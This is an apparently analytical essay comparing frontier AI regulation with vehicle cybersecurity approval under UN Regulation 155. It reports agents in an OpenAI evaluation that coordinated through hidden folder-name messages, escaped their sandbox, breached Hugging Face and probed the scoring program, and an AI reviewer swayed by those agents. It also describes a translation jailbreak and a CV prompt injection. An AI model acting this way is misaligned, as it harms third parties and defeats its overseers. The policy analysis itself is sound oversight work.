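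Suppose a woman asks a chatbot in Yoruba which cleaning products she should keep apart. The developer's safety training included little Yoruba, and the answer gives directions for making a toxic gas that the model would have withheld in English. Williams-King and colleagues describe translation as one way to get past safety checks, so attackers could use this route too. Her conversation is a safety failure under all the definitions, because nobody attacked the model. If she posts it online and someone copies her question to make the gas, the same words become a jailbreak, even though the flaw in the model hasn't changed.

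### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. OpenAI explains in its incident report that it was running the agents through ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it relied on an isolated environment, or sandbox, to contain them. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI didn't plan to release, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

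Some of the tasks were probably impossible. No model had solved 198 of the 898, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another came from that group. Starting on 8 July, agents left each other messages in folder names in Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on this message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, carried out the review with a researcher from Redwood Research. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory and used login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

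Accounts of the attack's purpose differ. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR found that agents had worked out the expected answers within hours, and that the attack's main aim was to learn how the scoring program worked. The agents wrongly assumed that the program would check how they had obtained each answer. Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have treated any of this as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who saw no attempt to break things. The written records of the agents' reasoning available to METR show agents joining in after noting that the attack was outside their assigned task. METR's review was limited because the researchers spent only six days at OpenAI and used AI to read most of the transcripts. According to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, METR's chief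 scientist said that this AI analysis was often swayed by the reasoning of the agents it was examining.

For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary security breach, because an outsider got in and took data. For OpenAI, it was a safety failure, because its own system harmed someone else without any person intending it. It was also a security failure, because the sandbox failed to contain the system. OpenAI lists messages between agents among the causes, because they led other agents to depart from their assigned goals. These messages worked much like prompt injections, but they came from OpenAI's own agents, with no human attacker behind them.

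OpenAI had several warnings. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory to pass messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July heavy use by agents made Artifactory unavailable, and responders then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI repaired the system and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, before the leaders responsible for incident response had grasped the significance of the messages between agents.

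The report concludes that agents' behaviour may not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident. It does not blame the delays on a dispute over labels, though, and staff may simply have underestimated the agents. As part of the remedies, OpenAI will specify which teams must respond to misaligned behaviour and who can decide to pause an activity or isolate a system. It also expects staff to pause the activity that triggered a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

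OpenAI calls the incident a rare confluence of events, but the factors behind it seem to be more common. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* mentions 44 earlier cases METR documented in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions. A stronger sandbox would help with some of these. But Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

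### Where the EU AI Act puts adversarial inputs

Under the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, the answer depends on the kind of AI. Article 15 sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that employers use to select job applicants. Its cybersecurity provisions cover poisoned training data and adversarial examples, which it describes as inputs designed to cause a model "to make a mistake". A separate paragraph on robustness covers errors and faults that arise without an attacker, including those from a system's interaction with people. The Article therefore divides failures by intent, much as Lin and colleagues do.

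This wording fits a deceived classifier better than a jailbreak. An accurate answer about weapons isn't a mistake in the ordinary sense, though a regulator might decide that failing to refuse is one. The Article also refers to attempts by unauthorised third parties, a phrase that more naturally describes someone who hides instructions in a document than a paying customer.

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. Among other duties, their developers must carry out and document adversarial testing as part of evaluating the model, so that they can find and reduce systemic risks. They must also ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A developer could defend placing jailbreak testing under either duty. The article appears to place it under risk evaluation and model theft under cybersecurity,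 but recital 115, in the explanatory text that precedes the articles, includes the circumvention of safety measures among the things that cybersecurity should take into account.

Both articles can apply to a single product. Suppose a company builds a recruitment tool on a general-purpose model, and an applicant hides an instruction in a CV that makes the tool rank that CV first. Article 15 requires the company to deal with this. The weakness may lie in the model, but the model's developer has to test for systemic risks, and one unfair ranking is unlikely to count as systemic. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may also fail to cover the internal research model that carried out most of the break-in.

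### One owner for each harm

The split in vehicle standards suggests a way to avoid the dispute over whether to call a jailbreak a safety or a security problem. A carmaker can make one team responsible for every misread stop sign, including signs that someone deliberately altered. An AI developer could likewise list the harms that an input can cause and make one person responsible for each, regardless of the sender's intent. For example, the person responsible for preventing the model from giving usable help with a weapon would receive the results of ordinary and jailbreak testing, along with reports of accidental failures. That person would also need the authority to stop a release or an evaluation. Safety and security specialists could keep their separate methods but report to the same person about each harm.

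The evidence for giving each hazard a single owner is modest. The golf-cart analysis by Bloomfield and colleagues combined accidental and malicious causes, but nobody has shown that carmakers with a single owner for each hazard build cars that are harder to deceive. There was also a real incident at OpenAI in which people saw the signs but the activity continued, and the company decided that it needed clearer ownership.

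A security engineer could object that intent matters because attackers adapt. Mud on a car's camera doesn't respond to defenses, whereas a person whose first jailbreak fails will try another and may share the one that works. A team that disregards intent may trust a low failure rate from ordinary use, even though that rate will be a poor guide once someone starts looking for failures.

The objection is right that accidental and deliberate failures call for different tests and sometimes different responses, but they don't require different owners. An owner needs to know how often the safeguard fails in ordinary use and whether it holds against skilled people who keep changing their approach. Suspending an account makes sense when its holder keeps attacking, but it would be absurd for the woman with the cleaning products. Both kinds of failure still need to reach the same person, because attackers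 adapt. A safety team might log the question in Yoruba as one failure in a million and move on. If the security team never heard of it, the next person to use that wording could get the same answer every time.

Single ownership would still leave owners dependent on specialists from both fields, who may disagree. A general-purpose model can also do more kinds of harm than anyone can list, so some harms would have no owner until they occurred. Khlaaf considers such a model's risks intractable to assess unless someone first states what the model is for. An owner inside one company also has no authority over another company. With the recruitment tool, the hidden instruction exploits the developer's model, but the toolmaker has to answer for the result. A regulator could ask the two companies to agree in writing which harms each owns.

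## What a vehicle cybersecurity approval certifies

Even if a carmaker has made someone responsible for each hazard, someone outside the company needs to judge the work. In Europe and Japan, type approval authorities do this for cybersecurity under UN Regulation 155. According to S&P Global Mobility, a market research firm, new vehicle types had to comply from July 2022 and all newly built vehicles from July 2024. An approval certifies that the maker has procedures for managing cyber risk and has applied them to the vehicle, but not that the vehicle can withstand an attack of any particular strength.

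A process requirement obliges a manufacturer to have and follow certain procedures. A performance requirement sets a result that the product must reach, such as stopping within a given distance from a given speed. A performance requirement for cybersecurity might be that three skilled attackers, given a month, must fail to take control of the brakes. Regulation 155 contains no requirement of this kind. In *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, the UK's Vehicle Certification Agency calls the Regulation "audit based" and says it needs a very different approach from conventional vehicle rules. The agency assesses the manufacturer's management system and interviews the people involved.

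### The maker's certificate

The maker needs a certificate for its Cyber Security Management System (CSMS) before it can get a vehicle approved. The CSMS is the set of organisational processes the maker uses to manage cyber risk, including finding and rating risks, testing vehicles, watching for attacks and responding to them, and handling risks from suppliers. These processes must cover development, production and the years afterwards, until no vehicle of the type is in use. The maker must deal with serious threats within a "reasonable timeframe", which the Regulation does not define.

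The maker submits a description of the system and a signed declaration that the processes are in place and will continue. If the authority is satisfied, it issues a certificate for at most three years. It may check the system at any time during that period and must withdraw the certificate if the maker no longer meets the requirements. At least once a year, the maker reports what its monitoring has found, including new attacks, and confirms that its protections still work. The authority verifies the report and can order the maker to repair a protection that has stopped working. If the report or the repair is inadequate, the authority can withdraw the certificate.

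If a maker's certificate expires or is withdrawn, UNECE treats this as a change to the approval of every vehicle model that depends on it. The authority may withdraw those approvals too if the conditions for granting them no longer hold. A maker therefore has a strong commercial reason to keep its processes in order, even for models approved years ago.

### The vehicle's approval

To get a vehicle type approved under the Regulation, the maker must identify the vehicle's critical elements and perform an "exhaustive" risk assessment, which also covers connections to outside systems. It must then protect the vehicle against the identified risks with "proportionate" measures and, before approval, carry out "appropriate and sufficient" testing to verify that these measures are effective. The maker chooses the tests and testers, and the Regulation does not specify how much skill or time the testers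 should have.

The authority, or a technical service working for it, checks the maker's documents on risks, suppliers, protections and test results. It also tests a vehicle, alone or together with the maker, to verify that the maker has implemented the measures it documented. The tests cover only a sample, which must focus on the risks that the assessment rated high but may include others.

The authority must refuse approval if the risk assessment is not exhaustive, or if the maker has left an identified risk without proportionate protection, has not tested enough, or has not supplied enough information. It must also refuse if aftermarket software has no properly secured place to run. A successful break-in by the authority's testers is not itself a ground for refusal, although it could show that a protection was inadequate.

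Suppose a maker considers the risk that someone will put a sticker on a stop sign. It rates the risk as negligible because few people know how to compute a pattern that fools the camera, and it adds no protection. The authority's sample focuses on high risks, so nobody may ever test the car with an altered sign. If the maker still says that the car can cope with altered signs, it is making an untested robustness claim, meaning that it says a system withstands attack although no required test has checked this. The authority could still dispute the rating, although the Regulation's annex does not list altered signs.

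Another maker might rate the same risk as high and program the car to compare each sign with a map. The authority could confirm that the comparison exists and works at a test junction. An attacker could choose a junction where the stop sign is new and the map is out of date. The car would still drive past the sign, even though the maker had implemented everything it documented.

### An assessment in Italy

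The Regulation gives little guidance on how an assessor should reach a verdict, so authorities write their own methods. Italy's Ministry of Sustainable Infrastructure and Mobility set out its procedure in *UN Regulation No. 155: Methods and criteria* (2022). An audit of the CSMS may take up to 21 days, five of them on site. Approving a vehicle type may take up to 17 days, including two for repeating tests. Each job needs a team of three, or two if one person is qualified for two roles. The cybersecurity expert must have a degree in engineering or architecture, five years in a technical service, in-depth knowledge of the Regulation and at least 40 hours of special training.

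The assessor gives each requirement 2 points if the maker fully meets it, 1 if it does so partly, and 0 if it does not meet it at all. For a vehicle type there are eight requirements. If all eight apply, the average is

*M* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₈) / 8,

where each *s* is the score for one requirement. The vehicle passes if *M* is at least 1.7 and no score is 0. Two partial scores give an average of 14/8 = 1.75, which is a pass, while three give 13/8 = 1.625, which is a fail. A vehicle could therefore get only partial marks for both its risk assessment and its testing and still win approval, provided that the repeated tests go well.

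The CSMS audit uses the same scores, but an average between 1.4 and 1.7 leads to corrections and another audit instead of an immediate failure. The form also awards an extra point if an outside company carried out the tests. This gives makers some reason to use outside testers, but on a form with 14 requirements, the extra point can also make up for a partial score on one of them.

For the vehicle itself, the technical service decides which of the physical tests to repeat, based on the risk analysis, the maker's earlier results and the threats in the annex. It supervises the tests at the maker's site or an accredited laboratory, normally with help from outside experts. The Italian ministry says the tests are meant to check whether the protections are effective, which goes further than the Regulation's wording about implementation. But the tests repeat what the maker has already tried, and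 an attacker would look for whatever the maker had missed.

The maker also has considerable influence over what risk counts as acceptable. Under the guidelines, which draw on an interpretation agreed at the UN, the remaining risk should stay within the maker's own stated tolerance, and the maker may argue that a negligible risk needs no protection. The assessor can question the maker's reasoning but has no common scale of attacks to check it against.

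Italy's checklist is meant to catch makers whose procedures exist only on paper. An assessor should mark a requirement as unmet if staff routinely bypass the processes for business reasons, if risks stay unresolved on a register for long periods, or if the maker assumes its cars are secure because nothing has gone wrong yet. The ministry also audits each certified maker at least once a year, although the Regulation makes this optional. These checks on how a company works are sensible and may reveal carelessness, but even a careful maker can have overlooked an attack.

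### The case for requiring procedures

One reason for this design is that vehicles differ too much for a single test. According to the session report quoted by GlobalAutoRegs, the British co-chair of the UN's cyber security group said in 2021 that the group was not planning a global technical regulation, a different kind of UN rule, because acceptance criteria were difficult to define. The criteria would depend on how a vehicle was equipped. A car that unlocks with a phone is open to attacks that cannot work on a car with only a metal key.

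Attacks change faster than regulators can amend a rule, so a fixed list of attacks that a car had to survive would soon be out of date. Regulation 155 requires the manufacturer to keep its risk assessment current and respond to new weaknesses, even after the car is sold.

The maker is also best placed to do much of the work, because it knows how the parts of its car communicate and has contracts with the companies that supply them. An authority with a small team could not reconstruct all this in a few weeks. Even makers struggle to see the whole supply chain, and according to the Italian guidelines, binding requirements are difficult to enforce beyond a supplier's own suppliers.

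These are good reasons not to rely on a fixed list of attacks, but they do not rule out independent attempts to break in. An authority could keep all its present procedures and also hire people to attack each new vehicle type for a set period, using any method they liked. The result would depend on the testers' skill, and a car that withstood them would not be secure against everyone. But the result would still be evidence about the car itself, which neither the maker's documents nor a repeat of the maker's tests can fully provide.

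### Different assessors, private results

Because countries accept each other's approvals, a lenient authority could lower standards in other countries too. To prevent this, the Regulation requires each authority to upload its assessment method to DETA, a secure UN database, before it grants its first approval. The other authorities then have 14 days to comment. If the authorities cannot settle a disagreement, a UN working party agrees on a common interpretation that all of them must follow. Authorities also upload each approval, with supporting documents, within 14 days of granting it.

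The method has to explain what "minimum performance levels" the authority has adopted for each requirement. Each authority chooses its own levels, and the Regulation does not require it to publish them. In Italy's public guidelines, the levels are average scores on a checklist. The levels do not describe attackers or how long a car should resist them.

The certificates reveal even less. The CSMS certificate names the maker, confirms that the maker meets the management system requirements, and gives the dates and the number of the audit report. The vehicle's approval form identifies the type and its test report. Neither document has a field for which attacks testers tried or how far they got. Makers can also keep part of the evidence on their own premises, as long as they let the authority inspect it. Buyers, insurers and outside researchers cannot tell which of two approved cars would be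 harder to attack. There are good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed test report could help a thief.

A maker can also get its certificate from one authority and its vehicle approval from another. An interpretation adopted in 2023, after workshops among authorities, clarified that authorities could recognise each other's certificates. In March 2026 Germany reported a case in which this split between authorities had caused problems with assessment and enforcement, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal to amend UN R155 and UN R156* (2026). The authority approving the vehicle has to judge how the maker applied its processes, but a different authority has examined those processes and can withdraw the certificate.

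Germany wanted one authority to issue both documents. GlobalAutoRegs' *EV and Hydrogen Fuel-Cell Vehicle Retrofits* summarises industry groups' objection that a CSMS covers a whole company and that makers typically use several authorities. The groups warned that a maker would need several approvals of the same system, and offered to give the second authority more information instead. The UN working party adopted an amended version of the proposal in September 2026, according to the meeting report quoted in GlobalAutoRegs' *Position on GRVA/2026/30* (2026). A vote is due in March 2027. The change could make it easier to hold a maker to account, but two authorities could still apply different standards to two similar cars.

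In March 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations backed a requirement that technical services auditing management systems follow ISO/IEC 17021, a standard for such auditors. Germany's representative said that UN vehicle rules increasingly contained process audits, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1958 Agreement* (2026). Better-trained auditors should reach more consistent verdicts on procedures, but they will still have no common level of attack resistance to check.

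### Cars withdrawn from sale

The most visible effect of the Regulation has been on older models. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan and most versions of the 718 Boxster and Cayman in Europe in 2024. According to DispatchLIVE's *End of the road for the petrol Porsche 718 and Macan in Europe* (2024), the company said compliance would cost too much and take too long because it would have to redevelop the electrical architecture. S&P Global Mobility examined nine models that the press had linked to the Regulation and confirmed the link for five: the three Porsches, the Audi R8 and the Audi TT. It estimated that adapting an existing model could easily cost more than $1 million, even for a small car with few features.

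These decisions show that the Regulation is more than a formality, because a large company gave up sales rather than redesign its cars. They are weaker evidence of how secure the cars were. The Macan dates from 2014, and S&P Global Mobility writes that most makers began to consider cyber security in design only around 2016, so the withdrawn cars may well have been easier to attack than newer ones. But Porsche dropped them because of the cost of compliance, and no authority had to show that anyone could break into them. The Cayman GT4 RS and Boxster Spyder RS could remain on sale because Porsche built so few, according to The Drive. Cars already on the road also stayed in use.

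Refusals and withdrawals of approval would be better evidence of how strictly authorities apply the rules. The Regulation requires an authority to report them to the other countries that apply the Regulation, but not to the public. Italy asks each applicant to declare that no other authority has refused or withdrawn approval for the same type, which should make it harder for a maker rejected by one authority to try another.

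Carmakers complain mainly that their duties after sale have no fixed end. The German carmakers' association, the VDA, says in the Lobbyregister entry *Einführung eines "End of Cybersecurity Supports (EoCSS)" in die UN ECE R155* (2025) that running a CSMS until the last vehicle of a type is gone is unworkable. It wants makers to provide active support until a set date and only monitor for problems after that. The VDA represents companies that would save money, but the difficulty is real, since a few cars of any popular model may survive for decades. The interpretation that Italy uses already lets a maker plan for the end of support, for instance by disconnecting functions that the car does not need. Under the VDA's proposal, an owner could be driving a car with a known weakness that the maker no longer had to repair.

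## Process duties on frontier AI developers compared with vehicle approval

The EU AI Act and state laws in California, New York and Illinois now impose duties on frontier AI developers similar to those UN Regulation 155 imposes on carmakers. Developers must describe in writing how they find and reduce serious risks, apply those procedures to each model, and report serious incidents. But no authority has to approve a model before its developer releases it. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House.

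### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer must test and secure the model, and must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that "may stem from the development" of the model. It must also report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The Article does not set a required result, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks.

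The *Code of Practice* (Oliver, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter asks for two main documents. The framework describes the company's general procedure for managing systemic risk, and the model report explains how the company applied that procedure to a particular model. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes the procedure in some detail:

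1. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation.
2. It writes scenarios of how each risk could lead to harm, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It compares the estimates with acceptance criteria that it set in advance. The criteria must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities.
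4. If a risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It should release the model only when every risk is acceptable.

The developer sends the model report to the AI Office before putting the model on the market, with a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, but does not have to wait for an answer. Both documents can stay largely private, because the chapter requires published summaries only for models that may be riskier than those already on sale, and only as far as publication helps to assess or reduce systemic risk. According to the law firm BCLP, the deadline for reporting an incident is two days after a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days after a serious cybersecurity breach.

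The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. A company that does not sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means" of compliance. Article 55 gives a presumption of compliance with the Act only to companies that follow official European standards. CSET describes signing the Code as bringing the same presumption, but the Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office could therefore find that a signatory followed the Code and still broke the law.

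The Commission has been able to act on such a finding since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, order the developer to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine the developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million.

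### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger to life.

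No official reviews the framework in advance, but the developer must follow it, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that sincerely believes its safeguards will hold, and has some grounds for the belief, would therefore probably not break the law by saying so, even if it had not tested them.

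New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That came closer to requiring a result than anything in California's law, although courts would have had to decide much of what "unreasonable" meant. The final version dropped the ban and largely follows California in requiring developers to publish frameworks. It is stricter than California's law in other ways: developers have 72 hours to report an incident, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeated violations.

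Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028. Of the American duties, these audits come closest to the inspection of a carmaker's management system. Their value will depend on the standard the auditors apply. If they only check whether a developer followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework could get a better report than one that had promised more.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. President Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court.

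| Rule | What the company must write down | Who checks | Required result | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Management processes, and a risk assessment and test results for each vehicle type | Approval authority, before sale and afterwards | No set level of resistance to attack | Authority refuses or withdraws approval |
| EU AI Act and Code | Framework and model report | AI Office, mainly after release | The developer's own acceptance criteria | Fine, ordered changes, restriction or recall |
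| California SB 53 | Public framework and a report for each new frontier model | No routine inspection; attorney general can sue | None beyond following the framework | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Public framework and incident reports | New state office; attorney general can sue | None set by the state | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| White House accord | Internal controls | Outside auditor and board committee | None set by law | No legal penalty |

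The California and EU documents overlap enough for one text to serve both. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written for an imaginary developer, draws mainly on the Code and secondarily on SB 53. It covers monitoring after release, independent outside assessors, the contents of model reports, and who in the company is responsible for risk. A large developer that already works this way needs to do little more to satisfy another such law. The Code allows smaller companies to write shorter reports, and California's heaviest duties don't apply to them.

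### Release without permission

Unlike a carmaker that needs type approval, an AI developer can release a model on the day it sends its model report, even if the AI Office has not read it. Under the Code, the company commits to "deciding whether or not to proceed" based on its own assessment. American self-certification of vehicles is a closer comparison, but NHTSA can test a car against a published standard, and the AI laws have no equivalent standard for jailbreaks.

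Problems found after release are harder to fix in some AI models than in cars. A recalled car can go back to a workshop, and a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change it or switch it off within hours. But a developer that has published a model's parameters for anyone to download can't recall the copies. The power to withdraw such a model from the market is therefore much less useful than a check before release.

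Approval before sale would also have missed the break-in at Hugging Face, which came from an internal test, mostly of a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. Engineers can test an unapproved car on a closed track, where a failure is unlikely to reach strangers, but an AI agent with a way onto the internet can reach them from inside the laboratory. A rule modelled on type approval would therefore need another check before a developer tests or uses a dangerous model internally. California's law partly addresses this by requiring frameworks to cover catastrophic risk from internal use, but again it does not require anyone outside the company to approve that use.

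### Who sets the thresholds

Vehicle authorities work from a shared regulation, inspect manufacturers regularly and let other countries' authorities comment on their methods. AI developers largely decide for themselves what to measure and how much risk to accept. Suppose two developers have equally capable models, and skilled testers need 40 hours to get dangerous biological advice from either one. One developer allows release if a jailbreak takes at least 20 hours of expert work, while the other requires at least 200. If both follow their own criteria, the first may release its model and the second may not. The AI Office could object that 20 hours is too few, but it would have no agreed minimum to cite.

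The contrast with cars is smaller than it first appears, because vehicle authorities choose their own minimum levels and Italy lets a maker apply its own tolerance for risk. But carmakers cannot keep inspectors out, whereas outside testing of an AI model before release may depend on the developer's goodwill. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives a recent example in which Anthropic did not let Britain's AI Security Institute test its Mythos 5.1 model before release, but a few days later committed to having outside evaluators work inside the company. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but Anthropic was free to decide either way.

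The Code improves on earlier practice by making developers set their criteria in advance. CSET notes that acceptable levels of risk had almost never been defined, which made it easy to judge a finished model acceptable when there was money to be made from it. A threshold recorded before testing is harder to relax, and the AI Office can ask a company to explain any later change.

Europe also has one possible advantage over vehicle approval. The AI Office supervises every such developer in the EU, so a company cannot look for a more lenient authority in another member state. But the Office has few staff. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put its evaluation unit at 36 people. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that 5 to 15 companies would fall under these duties, which would mean about two to seven staff per company. That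 is not absurdly few, given that Italy uses up to three people for as many as 17 days to approve one vehicle type. Still, the drafters wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit, and they warned that the computing threshold might soon cover hundreds of models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

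### Promises that the developer can rewrite

An approved vehicle type has a fixed description. If the manufacturer changes something that affects the type's cyber security, it must tell the approval authority, which can ask for a new assessment. An AI developer, by contrast, writes its own framework and can replace it later.

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the most demanding commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the policy, first published in 2023, the company had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. Under version 3.0, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The new version also introduced published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

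There is a case for allowing such changes. A company that wrote its policy in 2023 could not have known what models would do in 2026, and a framework that nobody could amend would soon be as outdated as a fixed list of attacks on cars. A company that paused alone might also achieve little if less careful competitors carried on. But this second reason also supports a common rule. A carmaker that redesigns a vehicle to pass approval doesn't lose the market to a rival that skips the work, because the rival needs approval too. A company that pauses voluntarily has no such protection, so it has most reason to abandon its promise when pausing would lose it the most business.

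The new laws allow developers to change their frameworks, within limits. In California, a large developer must follow its current published framework and must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. Signatories to the Code must send the AI Office their updated framework. These duties would expose a developer that quietly ignored its own framework. They do less to constrain a developer that openly adopts a weaker framework, explains why and then follows it, though the AI Office could still decide that the weaker framework falls short of Article 55.

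### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office began to use its new powers in late August 2026 by asking companies for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, dates the first requests to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies had received requests, so 29 August, the date given by Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, can't be the date of the first requests.

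Mondaq describes two groups of requests. One asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, independent external evaluation, and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said some developers had not received requests because officials were already in close contact with them.

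In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical discussions with developers its first tool of choice and reserves formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough. The summer's break-ins made that policy harder to sustain. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said it was high time for the companies to get their advanced models under control. He added that the Commission could restrict or recall models "in extreme cases", as Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*.

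In October attention turned to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. On 9 October the Act's Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts, held a special meeting on models that had escaped their developers' control. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* noted that by mid-October the Commission had not found a violation or imposed a penalty.

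The Act may not cover these incidents. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Lawyers cited by Constantin conclude that the Act does not cover internal testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said that they do once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as at Hugging Face. A court may have to choose between these readings. The official's reading fits the purpose of Article 55, which covers risks from a model's development, but the lawyers' reading fits the definition better, because a model that escapes from a test has still not been placed on the market.

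On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Virkkunen told ECO (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026) that the companies had answered the earlier requests and had reported incidents as the law requires. The Commission still had no overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. She said the companies themselves did not always know what their agents were doing, and that the next step could be a formal investigation.

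Virkkunen also said the Act requires companies to use outside experts to test very capable models. Article 55 does not mention outside experts. The expectation comes from the Code, so a company that has not signed the Code might dispute it.

These exchanges show that a duty to report is useful but limited. The AI Office knew to ask about particular incidents partly because companies had told it about them. But a company can report only what it has noticed, and OpenAI had missed the significance of several warnings before the attack on Hugging Face.

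### Would procedures alone repeat the vehicle record?

Critics of process rules can argue that these rules closely resemble Regulation 155. A developer can file a complete model report without meeting any common standard for resisting jailbreaks, much as a carmaker can win approval without anyone having tested how the vehicle responds to an altered stop sign. If regulators require only such reports, they will learn little about how hard the models are to misuse, even though they will learn a lot about how companies work.

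The usual objection to requiring a particular result, for AI as for cars, is that no agreed measure exists, so the requirement would be arbitrary. For AI, the problem is not only a lack of data. Scores also depend on developers' judgements, as Martino Lena shows with OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refused a task meant to measure a dangerous ability, and OpenAI counted each refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This avoids underestimating the danger, but another developer could count refusals as failures and report a lower score for the same behaviour. Martino Lena considers it overly optimistic to expect regulators to set fixed safety standards. She proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which developers make such judgements, and that each developer explain what it decided at every point.

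A poor measure could also do damage, because the easiest way to score well on a test of jailbreak resistance is to refuse more. A model that declined every chemistry question might pass but be useless to chemistry students. Brake tests don't have this problem, because a car that stops in a shorter distance has better brakes.

The reply justifies not setting a pass mark yet, but it doesn't justify leaving companies' claims unchecked. A regulator can require a developer to say what its safeguards should withstand, then have independent testers check whether they do. Suppose a company's criteria require that skilled testers fail to get weapons advice within 200 hours. If outsiders succeed in 15, the company has failed by its own standard, even without an industry-wide one. A company could still promise very little, but if the results were public, customers and legislators could see that, and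 regulators would gain comparable figures from which to set a minimum later.

The EU could start testing safeguards without a new law. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets out how developers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Such an evaluation could test whether a safeguard works as described in the model report, which a document request or an audit of procedures cannot establish.

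## How far vehicle perception is tested under attack

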